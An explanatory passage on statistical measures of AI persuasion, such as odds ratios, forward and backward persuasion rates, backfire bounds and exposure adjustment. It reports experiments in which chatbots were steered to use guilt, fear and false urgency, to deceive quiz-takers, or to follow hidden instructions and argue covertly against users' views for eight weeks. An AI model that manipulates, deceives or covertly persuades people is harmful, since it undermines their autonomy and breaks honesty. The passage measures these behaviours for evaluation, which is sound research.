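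Salvi and colleagues also write that GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time, "given that they were not equally persuasive". This figure matches the odds ratio divided by one plus the odds ratio (1.812/2.812).

In the finance task, if we pair a random person from the AI group with a random person from the card group, only the person who talked to the AI flipped in 42% of pairs, and only the card reader flipped in 12%. In the other 46%, both flipped or neither did. Among pairs where only one person flipped, that person was in the AI group 77.5% of the time. This is the odds ratio divided by one plus the odds ratio, or 3.44/4.44. The calculation is exact for a yes-or-no choice and approximate for a five-point scale.

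Leaving out the ties makes a big difference. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, a summary for journalists, states that models like GPT-4 were more persuasive than humans 64% of the time when they adapted their arguments to personal information. It doesn't mention ties. If 40% of pairs had tied, GPT-4 would have been ahead in 39% of all pairs and behind in 21%.

Salvi and colleagues also ran a simpler analysis that treats the five ratings as numbers. They consider it less appropriate statistically, but it is easier to picture. Debating GPT-4 when it had the participant's personal details moved ratings 0.36 points further towards the opponent than debating a person did, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.60. The average shift would be the same if 36 in 100 people had each moved one step further and the rest had not.

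The study is now weak evidence that personal details make AI more persuasive, though it is often cited for that claim. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% compared with a human opponent, and the interval from −16.2% to +77.3% includes zero. The original article reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the details than without them, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation error in that comparison. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the apparent benefit of the details could be due to chance.

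## Persuasion rates

The persuasion rate is the share of people moved to the target choice among those who would not otherwise have made it. If a chatbot raises the share of people who make that choice by 15 percentage points, its persuasion rate is 100% when the baseline is 85%, because it has persuaded everyone it could, but about 17% when the baseline is 10%.

### Fox News and the voters who already agreed

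The measure comes from research on television. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) studied the conservative Fox News Channel, which launched on American cable in October 1996. By November 2000, about a fifth of the 9,256 towns in the study could get it by cable. Among otherwise similar towns, whether a town had the channel seemed largely accidental. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with the channel than in towns without it.

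A shift that small could still come from a convincing channel, because most residents didn't watch it and many who did would have voted Republican anyway. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore estimated what share of its non-Republican viewers it had convinced to vote Republican. They estimated 3% to 8% when they counted as viewers everyone who recalled watching it in the past week, and 11% to 28% when they counted only people who had recorded at least half an hour of viewing in a diary.

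These estimates group Democratic voters with people who would not have voted at all. A later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, uses "persuasion rate" for Democrats who switched and "mobilization rate" for nonvoters who turned out. To interpret a persuasion rate, readers need to know which people the researchers counted as open to persuasion.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, calculated the rate for studies of consumers, voters, donors and investors. In one of them, a clothing retailer sent some customers 17 catalogues instead of 12:

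| Customers | Bought something, 12 catalogues | Bought something, 17 catalogues | Difference | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrequent buyers | 33.9% | 36.7% | 2.8 points | 4.2% |
| Frequent buyers | 66.8% | 69.1% | 2.3 points | 6.9% |

The extra catalogues had a larger effect on infrequent buyers in percentage points, but a larger effect on frequent buyers by the persuasion rate, because fewer frequent buyers were left to persuade. The two measures can therefore rank the same results differently, although chance could explain the gaps between the two groups here.

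### Deriving the formula

*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2019) uses potential outcomes to define the persuasion rate as the probability that a person would make the target choice with the message, given that they would not make it without the message. The published version (Jun and Lee, 2023) shows that the formula economists had commonly used, which also adjusts for partial exposure, often overstates this probability.

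The calculation is simplest when everyone assigned to the message receives it and nobody else does. Akbulut and colleagues' finance task fits this case well, because people in the AI groups had to exchange at least five rounds of messages with the model and people in the card group never talked to it.

In terms of the four types of people, those who would not make the target choice without the AI are the people it moves and the people who never choose the target:

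share moved + share who never choose it = 1 − p0

The persuasion rate is the share moved divided by this total. If the AI pushes nobody away, the share moved is simply p1 − p0, so:

persuasion rate = (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0)

Comparing the explicitly steered model with the cards gives a persuasion rate of 30.0/64.8, or 46%. The model changed the choice of nearly half of the people who would have kept most of their money in their original fund after reading the cards.

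Everyone in this calculation began opposed to the promoted fund, including the 35.2% whom the formula leaves out because they would have changed their minds after reading the cards.

The formula can also be written using the people who hold out:

persuasion rate = 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0)

In the finance task, 34.9% of participants held out after talking to the model, compared with 64.8% after reading the cards. The persuasion rate is the percentage by which the AI reduced this share relative to the cards, which is 1 − 34.9/64.8, or 46%.

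This version also makes it easier to work out a margin of error. The ratio of the two shares is 0.538, and the standard error of its natural logarithm is:

√(1/175 − 1/502 + 1/282 − 1/435) = 0.070

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors on the log scale gives a 95% interval of 0.468 to 0.617 for the ratio. Subtracting these limits from 1 gives an interval of 38% to 53% for the persuasion rate.

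Epidemiologists use the same calculation for vaccine efficacy. If 10% of unvaccinated people and 2% of vaccinated people catch a disease, the vaccine's efficacy is 1 − 2/10, or 80%. The persuasion rate uses the share of people who hold out in place of the share who fall ill.

The psychologist Patricia Cheng derived the same formula in a different way in 1997, from a theory of how people judge "causal power", the strength with which a cause produces an effect. In Cheng's theory, people can judge a cause's strength only from cases where the effect would otherwise be absent. If a lamp is already on, for example, pressing a second switch doesn't show whether that switch can turn it on.

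Unlike odds ratios, persuasion rates for subgroups average out to the rate for the whole group when each subgroup is weighted by the number of its members who would not otherwise make the target choice. In the earlier example, the AI raised the share choosing the fund from 20% to 60% among new investors and from 55% to 70% among experienced ones, so the persuasion rates are 50% and 33%. Of every 100 investors, 66 would not otherwise choose the fund, and 48 of those 66 are new investors. New investors therefore get most of the weight, and the overall rate is 45%.

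### If the AI pushes some people away

The formula depends on the no-backfire assumption. If the AI pushed some people away from the promoted fund, it must have moved more than 30 people in 100 to produce the same net gain. Several combinations fit the finance result:

| Pushed away, as a share of all participants | Moved, as a share of all participants | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0% | 46% |
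| 5.0% | 35.0% | 54% |
| 10.0% | 40.0% | 62% |
| 34.9% | 64.8% | 100% |

The last row shows the most extreme case possible, because the AI can't have pushed away more than the 34.9% of people who held out after talking to it.

Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, give bounds on the persuasion rate that don't require the no-backfire assumption. The rate is at least (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0), or zero if that is negative, and at most p1/(1 − p0), capped at 100%. The finance result is therefore consistent with any rate from 46% to 100%, even before accounting for sampling error.

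The formula counts only the net gain, so when there is backfire, the true persuasion rate is higher than the formula's result. The 46% is therefore a conservative estimate of how often the model can persuade someone, but it may not accurately indicate how many choices the model changes. In the last row of the table, almost every participant would have chosen differently after reading the cards.

Such an extreme mixture is hard to believe, and even rough evidence about how often the model backfires can narrow the range. If an evaluator had good reason to think that the model pushed away no more than 5% of participants, they could put the persuasion rate between 46% and 54%.

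### When backfire is likely

Jun and Lee (2026) suggest in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* that people may move away from a message because they distrust it or find it annoying, and that an overly manipulative message may provoke resistance. This is a particular concern in studies that instruct a model to use guilt or false urgency.

In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, some participants said, without being asked, that they had seen signs that the AI had ulterior motives. Among people discussing purchases, 13.2% said this after talking to the manipulative agent and 28.9% after talking to the one that also had a list of psychological tactics. Nobody said it after talking to the neutral agent. Someone who suspects a trick may avoid the option the AI recommends, although the study did not test this.

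In Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, shoppers decided whether to keep their chosen book or take a dollar instead, then decided again after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people who had used a persuading chatbot. It fell by 1.2 points among those who had used the search engine, which could be due to chance.

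Only 22.3% of people who used the openly persuading chatbot reported any bias before the researchers told them about it. Persuasion may therefore backfire less often while people don't know that an AI is trying to persuade them.

The plausibility of the no-backfire assumption also depends on the comparison group. If that group has no contact with a persuader, backfire occurs only when the AI puts someone off. If it reads persuasive cards, backfire can occur simply because someone finds the cards more convincing than the chatbot. In the finance task, the assumption holds only if everyone the cards would have flipped would also have flipped after talking to the model. Some people surely prefer six short arguments to a long chat, so it is safer to treat the 46% as a minimum.

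### Negative estimates

In the health task, the non-explicitly steered model strengthened 50.0% of preferences and the cards strengthened 57.7%, so the formula gives a persuasion rate of −18%.

A share of people can't be negative, so either chance produced the result, or the no-backfire assumption is false and the model pushed at least 7.7% of participants away from the supplement, compared with the cards. By Jun and Lee's bounds, the true persuasion rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the two rates give no information about how many people the model moved towards the supplement.

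Reversing the calculation is more informative. Of the people who would have strengthened their preference after reading the cards, the model kept at least (57.7 − 50.0)/57.7, or 13%, from doing so. Cheng's theory uses the same formula for causes that prevent an effect.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow seem to have treated staying at home as the target choice for a study of the arrival of television in the United States. Turnout was 54.5% with television and 56.5% without it, yet they report a positive persuasion rate of 4.4%. Calculating the rate for staying at home gives the same figure, after allowing for television reaching only 80% of people.

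Small negative estimates often arise by chance. In the same health task, 40.7% of people who began opposed flipped after talking to the non-explicitly steered model, compared with 46.3% after reading cards. This gives a persuasion rate of about −11%, but the difference is not statistically significant. Researchers should still report the negative figure, because replacing every such result with zero would make the average across experiments too high.

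### What random assignment can test

If an AI pushes nobody away from the target choice, p1 must be at least as high as p0 in every subgroup that researchers define before the conversation. A p1 clearly below p0 in any of these subgroups would refute the assumption, even if the overall effect is positive.

Suppose 20 of every 100 participants say beforehand that they distrust AI:

| | People | Would choose the fund without the AI | Choose it with the AI |
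|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust AI | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 25 | 60 |
| **Total** | **100** | **35** | **65** |

The totals are close to the finance result and give the same persuasion rate of 46%. But the breakdown by subgroup shows that the AI pushed away at least five people and moved at least 35, which raises the minimum persuasion rate to 35/65, or 54%.

The assumption may be false even if no subgroup shows a shortfall, because every subgroup could contain a few people whom the AI pushed away and more whom it persuaded. Jun and Lee make this point about a Chinese school curriculum that the government designed to change students' political views. An earlier study found no significant effects opposite to those intended, which suggests little backfire on average, but some students could still have reacted against a curriculum they saw as coercive.

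### Starting from the people who made the choice

An investigator often meets the problem from the other end. Suppose a regulator learns that 1,000 customers moved their savings into an unsuitable fund after talking to a chatbot, and wants to know how many did so because of it. Jun and Lee call the answer the backward persuasion rate. It is the share of people who made the target choice with the message who would not have made it otherwise:

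backward persuasion rate = (p1 − p0)/p1

The original measure, called the forward persuasion rate, has the same numerator as the backward persuasion rate. The forward rate leaves out people who would have made the target choice anyway, and the backward rate leaves out people who resist the message.

In the finance task, the backward rate is 30.0/65.1, also 46%, so about 150 of the 327 people who flipped would not have flipped if they had read the cards instead. The two rates match only because the share who flipped with the AI (65.1%) happens to be close to the share who did not flip with the cards (64.8%).

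The forward and backward persuasion rates can be very different. In the conspiracy trial by Costello and colleagues, 23.1% of people ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale after the AI disputed their theory, compared with 1.5% after an unrelated chat. The forward rate is 22% because the AI failed to move most people across the midpoint, and the backward rate is 93% because nearly all the crossings that did occur were due to the AI.

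For harmful outcomes, the backward rate is the share of observed errors that remains after subtracting the baseline errors. In the quiz experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, which compared Claude with paid human persuaders, Claude's deception raised the share of wrong answers from 29.8% to 44.9%. The backward rate is therefore 15.1/44.9, or about a third. The forward rate is 22%, meaning Claude led people to get wrong about a fifth of the answers they would otherwise have got right.

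The backward rate is the same quantity as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "probability of necessity". Jun and Lee describe it as useful for assessing causation in law and policy. A civil court may ask whether it is more likely than not that a product caused a person's loss, which means a probability above 50%. At first sight, the finance result of 46% falls just short of that standard.

But this figure is also a minimum. Without the no-backfire assumption, the backward rate could be as high as (1 − p0)/p1, which is 99.5% here. The figure is an average over everyone who flipped, so evidence about a particular person, such as a record that she planned the same investment the week before, could make the probability for her much higher or lower.

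An investigator can't calculate the backward rate from the victims alone, because it depends on what similar people choose without the AI. The baseline also has to suit the question. If the victims would otherwise have seen no sales material, a rate calculated against persuasive cards would understate the chatbot's responsibility.

### Baselines close to 100%

When almost everyone would make the target choice anyway, the forward rate depends on a handful of people. Suppose 490 of 500 people in a comparison group choose a product, leaving ten who don't. These are some possible results for 500 people who talk to a chatbot:

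| People who hold out with the AI | Percentage-point difference | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 12 | −0.4 | −20% |

Here, a chatbot can seem powerful or weak depending on whether two or three people change their minds. In the first row, the 95% interval for the persuasion rate is about −45% to 83%, whereas the interval for the percentage-point difference is only −0.5 to 2.5 points. If the baseline is 100%, nobody is left to persuade and the forward rate is undefined. The backward rate is similarly unstable when very few people make the target choice with the AI.

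The baseline also matters when it is well below 100%. In the quiz experiment, truthful human persuaders raised the share of correct answers by 7.8 percentage points from a baseline of 70.2%, and deceptive ones lowered it by the same amount. Yet the persuasion rate was more than twice as high for truthful persuaders (7.8/29.8, or 26%) as for deceptive ones (7.8/70.2, or 11%), because truthful persuaders had fewer answers left to change.

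### Shoppers and people seeking advice

Both forward and backward rates can be calculated for the e-book experiment and for the one in which people sought advice about purchases or emotional problems. For the advice experiment, p1 is the share of decisions that switched to a harmful option after a conversation with the manipulative agent:

| Experiment and comparison | p0 | p1 | Forward rate | Backward rate |
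|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-books: persuading chatbot and search engine | 22.4% | 61.2% | 50% | 63% |
| E-books: persuading chatbot and neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 61.2% | 47% | 56% |
| Emotional problems: manipulative agent and neutral agent | 12.8% | 42.3% | 34% | 70% |
| Purchases: manipulative agent and neutral agent | 28.3% | 61.4% | 46% | 54% |

Salvi and colleagues use "Persuasion Rate" for the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book, so their 61.2% is a raw success rate. The forward rate compared with the search engine is 50% (interval roughly 43% to 56%), meaning that the persuading chatbot moved about half the shoppers who would not have chosen a sponsored book through the search engine. Without the no-backfire assumption, the chatbot's and search engine's success rates are consistent with a forward rate anywhere from 50% to 79%.

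The no-backfire assumption is probably false in this experiment. Which book someone chooses from a catalogue of thousands depends partly on chance, and the sponsored books were also selected at random. Someone who would have chosen a sponsored book with the search engine might well have chosen an unsponsored one with the chatbot, even without any annoyance or distrust.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a shopper's choice with the search engine doesn't help predict what she would choose with the chatbot. Then 61.2% of the people who would not have picked a sponsored book with the search engine would pick one with the chatbot, the same share as among all shoppers. That 61.2% would be the persuasion rate under Jun and Lee's definition, and about 9% of all shoppers would count as "pushed away" by the chatbot purely by chance.

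By the same reasoning, if a chatbot had no influence and the share choosing sponsored books stayed at 22.4%, its persuasion rate would be 22.4% under the definition but zero under the formula. When choices involve this much luck, the formula measures the AI's influence better than the definition it comes from.

The rates for the advice experiment need more caution because they count switches to any harmful option, including ones the agent was not promoting, and because the neutral agent's help may account for part of the gap. The paper's abstract gives conflicting figures for purchases, which would lower the forward rate from 46% to 41% and the backward rate from 54% to 43%.

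## Adjusting for who was actually exposed

The simple formula for the persuasion rate works when everyone assigned to the AI talks to it and nobody else does. But often some people close the chat after one message, the model refuses to argue for the target choice, or people in the comparison group use a chatbot on their own. Researchers then have to decide whether to estimate the effect of giving people an AI or the effect of using it.

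### From assignment to exposure

Suppose a bank offers a randomly chosen half of its customers a chatbot that promotes a particular fund. Only customers who get the offer can use the chatbot, and only 60% of them do. Among all customers who get the offer, 36% choose the fund, compared with 30% of those who don't.

The effect of assignment is 36% − 30%, or 6 percentage points. It compares the two groups as they were randomly assigned, so it includes the 40% who ignored the chatbot and requires no assumptions about why they did. The bank can also use it to predict how many more customers will choose the fund if it makes the same offer to similar people.

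To estimate the effect of using the chatbot, researchers divide by the difference in exposure:

complier effect = effect of assignment / (share exposed in the AI group − share exposed in the comparison group)

Here, dividing the 6-point difference between the groups by the 60% of customers who use the chatbot when offered it gives 10 points. Suppose each group has 100 customers. Forty would ignore the chatbot if offered it, so the offer can't change what they choose. All six extra fund buyers must come from the other 60, which is a rate of 10 in 100. Those 60 are the compliers, who use the AI if assigned to it and not otherwise.

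The division relies on these assumptions:

- Chance decided who got the offer.
- The offer changes how many people use the chatbot.
- The offer affects choices only through use of the chatbot. This is called the exclusion restriction, and it would fail if the offer itself advertised the fund.
- Nobody would use the chatbot only if they had not been assigned to it. This is also known as monotonicity, but it concerns exposure, whereas the no-backfire assumption concerns choices.

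The complier effect is a net figure, so it doesn't require the no-backfire assumption, but it applies only to compliers. The 40 customers who ignored the chatbot may distrust AI. If the bank had made them use the chatbot, it might have had no effect on them, or the opposite effect.

Dividing by 0.6 also increases the margin of error. If the effect of assignment is 6 points, give or take 4, the complier effect is 10 points, give or take about 7. Adjusting for exposure therefore doesn't help when the effect of assignment is too small to tell apart from zero.

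### The persuasion rate among compliers

The complier effect of 10 points doesn't reveal what share of the persuadable compliers the chatbot persuaded. That depends on how many compliers would have chosen the fund anyway, which may differ from the 30% for all customers. Both of these possibilities fit the bank's overall results:

| Per 100 customers | Compliers' baseline is 50% | Compliers' baseline is 10% |
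|---|---|---|
| Compliers who choose the fund without the chatbot | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Compliers who choose it with the chatbot | 36 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Other customers who choose it | 0 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Persuasion rate among compliers | 6/30 = 20% | 6/54 = 11% |

Jun and Lee call the figure in the last row the local persuasion rate. The bank can work out which column is right if it knows who used the chatbot and what each person chose. If 24 of the 40 customers who ignored the offer chose the fund, random assignment implies that about 24 of the 30 fund buyers in the comparison group would also have ignored it. That leaves about six fund buyers among the compliers, a baseline of 10%.

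In general, under the no-backfire assumption:

local persuasion rate = effect of assignment / (N0 − N1)

N0 is the share of the comparison group who neither use the AI nor make the target choice, and N1 is the same share of the AI group. In the second column, N0 is 70% and N1 is 16%, which gives 6/54 again.

An evaluator might instead want the persuasion rate for all customers, including those who ignored the chatbot. The data only give bounds on this rate. The lower bound is the effect of assignment divided by 1 − p0, which is 6/70, or 8.6%. The true rate would equal this if the chatbot could not have persuaded any of the 40 customers who ignored it. If it would have persuaded all of those 40 who were not already choosing the fund, the rate would equal the upper bound, which is 46/70 (66%) in the first column and 22/70 (31%) in the second.

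Jun and Lee show that the lower bound is the same whether or not researchers know who was exposed. Better records of exposure can only reduce the upper bound or let researchers calculate the rate for compliers.

### An impossible persuasion rate

Economists have usually adjusted for exposure differently, following DellaVigna and Kaplan's study of Fox News. They divide the complier effect by 1 − p0, where p0 is the baseline for everyone. For the bank this gives 10/70, or 14%, which is wrong for both columns. The numerator is calculated for compliers and the denominator for all customers, so the result is not the persuasion rate of either group unless the compliers are typical.

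It need not even be a possible percentage. In an experiment by Gerber, Karlan and Bergan, some households in Virginia received a free subscription to *The Washington Post* before the state's 2005 election for governor. Jun and Lee reanalysed the answers of 701 people, counting someone as exposed if they read a newspaper at least several times a week:

| | Offered the *Post* | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
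| People | 286 | 415 |
| Read a newspaper regularly | 56.3% | 49.9% |
| Voted for the Democrat | 34.6% | 29.6% |

The effect of assignment on voting is 5.0 points and the difference in exposure is 6.4 points, so the complier effect is 78 points. Dividing that by the 70.4% of the comparison group who did not vote for the Democrat gives a "persuasion rate" of 110%.

Jun and Lee estimate 81% for compliers and between 7% and 63% for everyone. The 81% is weak evidence because its 80% confidence interval runs from 12% to 100%. The interval is wide because so few people changed their reading habits that a small chance difference in votes changes the estimate a lot. The exclusion restriction is also doubtful, because someone who already read another newspaper could have switched to the *Post* and been influenced by it, but the analysis would count no change in exposure.

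The estimate depends heavily on how exposure is defined. DellaVigna and Gentzkow counted every household that didn't turn down the subscription as exposed, which was 94% of those offered one, though some of these households may not have read the newspaper. With that definition, and the experiment's published voting figures of 49% and 41%, the usual formula gives 14.4%.

Jun and Lee also recalculated persuasion rates from studies of voter turnout:

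| What people were exposed to | Difference in exposure | Usual formula | Lower bound, everyone | Lower bound, compliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door-to-door canvassing, first study | 27.9 points | 15.6% | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Door-to-door canvassing, second study | 29.3 points | 11.5% | 3.4% | 8.2% |
| Phone calls from a youth campaign | 73.7 points | 20.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Phone calls to people aged 18 to 30 | 41.4 points | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
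| Television (outcome: not voting) | 80.0 points | 4.4% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| A local newspaper | 25.0 points | 12.9% | 3.2% | 4.0% |

In the first study, 47.2% of people assigned to canvassing voted, compared with 44.8% of the rest. The lower bound for everyone is 2.4/55.2, or 4.3%. The usual formula divides this by the 27.9% whom the canvassers reached, giving 15.6%. The two figures are furthest apart when few people are exposed, as with the newspaper. The 4.3% is a minimum rather than a corrected estimate, and in four of the six rows the data are consistent with any rate up to 100%. (The turnout and *Washington Post* estimates are the same in Jun and Lee's 2019 draft and in the final manuscript of the article published in 2023.)

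Another of their examples is an experiment by Chen and Yang, who gave students in China free access to the uncensored internet and encouraged them to use it. The usual formula gives persuasion rates above 100% for six of 11 outcomes, and as high as 193% for one. The local persuasion rates for the same outcomes run from 39% to 87%. For two outcomes the usual formula gives a lower figure than the local rate, so it doesn't always exaggerate.

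Jun and Lee estimated Fox News's persuasion rate among compliers, the people who watched the channel only if their cable company carried it. Their lower bound was 12% or 38%, depending on which local differences they controlled for. For the public as a whole, the rate could be anywhere from about 1% to nearly 100%.

### People who leave the conversation

Researchers who know that some participants abandoned the chat may be tempted to analyse only those who finished it. But the people who finish are not a random sample. Suppose the bank's chatbot has no influence at all, so that 30 customers in every 100 choose the fund with or without it. Customers who already like the fund are more willing to chat about it. Of the 60 who finish the conversation, 24 choose the fund, and of the 40 who leave early, six do:

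| Comparison | Rates | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to the chatbot and the comparison group | 30% and 30% | 0 points |
| People who finished and the comparison group | 40% and 30% | 10 points |
| People who finished and people who left early | 40% and 15% | 25 points |

Random assignment made the full groups alike. The comparison group also contains about 40 people who would have left the chat early, but nobody can identify them because they were never offered the chat. Removing the early leavers from the chat group alone therefore undoes the randomisation.

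If people leave the chat but still answer the final question, researchers can keep them in the analysis and report the effect of assignment. If people leave the study, their final choices are missing, and dividing by exposure can't recover them. Suppose 5% of the AI group and 2% of the comparison group leave the study, and 40% and 30% of those remaining make the target choice. The observed difference is 10 points, but the true difference could be from 6.6 to 13.6 points, depending on what the missing people chose. The width of that range is the sum of the two dropout rates, so a few per cent of dropout can matter a lot when effects are small.

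Comparing group sizes can reveal uneven allocation or dropout. In the finance task run by Akbulut and colleagues, the results cover 1,020 people who read cards and 1,144 who talked to the explicitly steered model. If participants had been equally likely to be assigned to either group and equally likely to stay in it, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time. The researchers say only that they assigned about a third of participants to each condition, so the allocation may have been slightly uneven, but unequal dropout could also have produced the gap. Nearly equal shares of the two groups started out opposed to the promoted fund, which is reassuring.

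Because conversations had a five-round minimum, almost everyone who finished was exposed. The minimum also means that the study estimates the effect of a compulsory conversation, since a person who would normally have left after one reply must either keep typing or abandon the study. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, observe that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change under "enforced exposure" of this kind.

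Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between receiving a persuasive message and then accepting it. Studies that require every participant to have a conversation don't separate these steps. If a conversation persuades 30 of every 100 people who have it, but only 2% of an app's users would ever have one, the effect across all users is 0.6 percentage points. Even this estimate assumes that the 2% would respond as the paid participants did.

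### Other chatbots and refusals

Exposure in the comparison group also dilutes the effect of assignment. If 20% of the bank's comparison group used the same chatbot, the difference in exposure would fall from 60 points to 40. With a complier effect of 10 points, the effect of assignment would fall from 6 points to 4, and dividing 4 by 0.4 would still give 10.

That works only if both groups use the same AI. Someone in a comparison group who asks her usual assistant about the fund hasn't used the steered model, so counting her as exposed would be a mistake. Removing her would also be a mistake, because when assistants are common, asking one is part of what people do without the steered model. The study then estimates the effect of the steered model compared with people's normal habits. Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants from leaving the browser window, mainly so that they couldn't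 look up the fictitious campaign groups. This also made it harder to consult another chatbot, except on a phone.

People can also go unexposed because the AI refuses to persuade them. Suppose everyone uses the bank's chatbot, but the model declines to promote the fund in 40% of conversations, and the effect of assignment is again 6 points. That is the effect of the model with its safeguards working. If the refusals themselves influence nobody, the effect in the conversations where the model cooperates is 10 points (6 divided by 0.6), which is a better guide to what might happen if somebody disabled the safeguards. The effect without safeguards could still differ from 10 points, because the model may refuse most often with people who sound vulnerable, and they might be the easiest to persuade.

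An evaluator shouldn't delete the refused conversations, because whether a model refuses can depend on what the user writes. Deleting them would then remove particular kinds of people from one group only. Refusals can also influence people. If the model reveals that it has instructions to push the fund and won't follow them, some customers may turn against the fund. The exclusion restriction would then be false, and dividing by 0.6 would give the wrong answer.

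### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that shows how much exposure can matter. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The issue was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

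For the next eight weeks, the covert group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view on basic income, at most once per conversation, whenever the subject fitted in naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without those instructions. In the final survey, one of those two groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while everyone else chatted about something unrelated.

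| | Covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 1,422 | 632 |
| Heard the AI argue its assigned side | 44% | almost everyone who took the final survey |
| Typical amount of text about basic income | 54 words per conversation that mentioned it | 212 words |
| Change in support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Change on a three-question index | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |

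The percentage-point figures measure how far assignment moved people in the direction the AI argued. In these figures, support counts as a vote for the policy and a neutral answer counts as a vote against it. The index figures express each effect as a fraction of the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. The covert effect on the index is only just statistically significant by the researchers' planned one-sided test.

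Covert exposure was low even though participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 60% of the group eventually saw at least one mention. The chatbot sometimes hedged, so only 44% of the group had a conversation in which it argued its assigned side. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention. Velez and colleagues then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested economic topics to discuss, to create more openings. They estimate that reaching 60% without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

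To see whether low exposure explains the small effect, the researchers calculated the complier effect. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment raised the share who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.07 standard deviations (their more exact figure is 0.068, with an interval from 0 to 0.136). The effect of the open conversation was still about five times as large. Whether people heard the argument therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the roughly tenfold gap between the two effects.

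The rest may come from the covert messages being weaker and less recent. A couple of sentences about basic income in a chat about job hunting are a much smaller dose than a conversation devoted to the subject. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some of the covert group had last heard about basic income weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations offered an opening to bring up basic income within 24 hours of the final survey, the effect of assignment was 0.099 standard deviations, and the complier effect was 0.14.

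Velez and colleagues warn against treating that last comparison as causal, because it selects people by what they did after the experiment began. But they applied the same test to every group, looking for openings in what participants wrote. The covert group had no more openings than the others, so the comparison may be roughly fair. It would have been much worse to select only the covert participants who had heard about basic income and compare them with everybody in the other groups.

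A safer way to study the dose is to predict it from information collected before the experiment. The researchers ran each person's earlier conversations through the covert instructions to predict how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third of the covert group with the most predicted opportunities averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but the effect on their opinions was no larger. This doesn't prove that repetition has no effect, because people who often discuss money and work may also hold firmer views about basic income.

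In a pilot study, by contrast, researchers paid people to discuss social media with the same chatbot, which either had covert instructions to stress the benefits of social media or gave a balanced account. The covert instructions moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. The topic and the comparison were different, but the result suggests that covert instructions can have a noticeable effect when the subject is certain to come up anyway.

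About 81% of each group answered the final survey, and those who answered were similar across groups in their earlier views, platform use and demographics. Equal dropout rates don't guarantee that the same kinds of people left each group. If everyone had the same chance of changing, the most extreme assumptions about the missing 19% in each group would allow an effect up to 19 points higher or lower than the one observed. Otherwise, the difference could be larger. The conclusion therefore depends on the evidence that those who answered were similar across groups.

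A company that secretly adds such an instruction to a popular assistant should expect something like the 1-point result, at least on this issue and with an instruction this restrained. The 21-point result applies to people who have a conversation about the policy because a survey asks them to.

### Can tactics count as exposure?

The same reasoning might seem to offer a way to measure the effect of manipulative tactics. In the policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues used an automated judge to check every reply for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, false promises, pressure to conform, false urgency or scarcity, attempts to make people doubt their surroundings, and attempts to make them doubt their own perception. The most common were appeals to fear, maligning other groups and appeals to guilt.

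The model's instructions were randomly assigned, so an analyst could treat explicit steering as the assignment and cues as the exposure. The share of people who signed a petition was 1.5 points higher under explicit steering than under non-explicit steering. Dividing this by the 21.5-point difference in the share of replies with cues (30.3% against 8.8%) gives 7 points, supposedly the effect of going from cues in no replies to cues in every reply. With about 1,200 people in each group, the margin of error on that estimate would be about 18 points either way.

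The figure also changes if the analyst counts people instead of replies. If a conversation had five replies and cues occurred independently, 84% of people would see at least one cue under explicit steering and 37% under non-explicit steering. Dividing 1.5 by the difference of 0.47 gives an effect of about 3 points.

Neither figure is the effect of the cues, because the exclusion restriction is false. The two sets of instructions can also change the accuracy, tone and forcefulness of the conversation, and introduce tactics the judge wasn't looking for. If the explicit instructions made the arguments more forceful and won over four people in every 100, while the extra guilt and fear put off four others, the two groups would have identical outcomes. Dividing would then give an estimated effect of zero for the cues.

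Because there were eight cues, a single random split could estimate only their combined effect, even if nothing else differed between the conditions. Appeals to fear might repel people while false urgency persuades them, and these effects could cancel out. The researchers detected no significant effect of adding the explicit instructions, but that doesn't show that any particular tactic is harmless.

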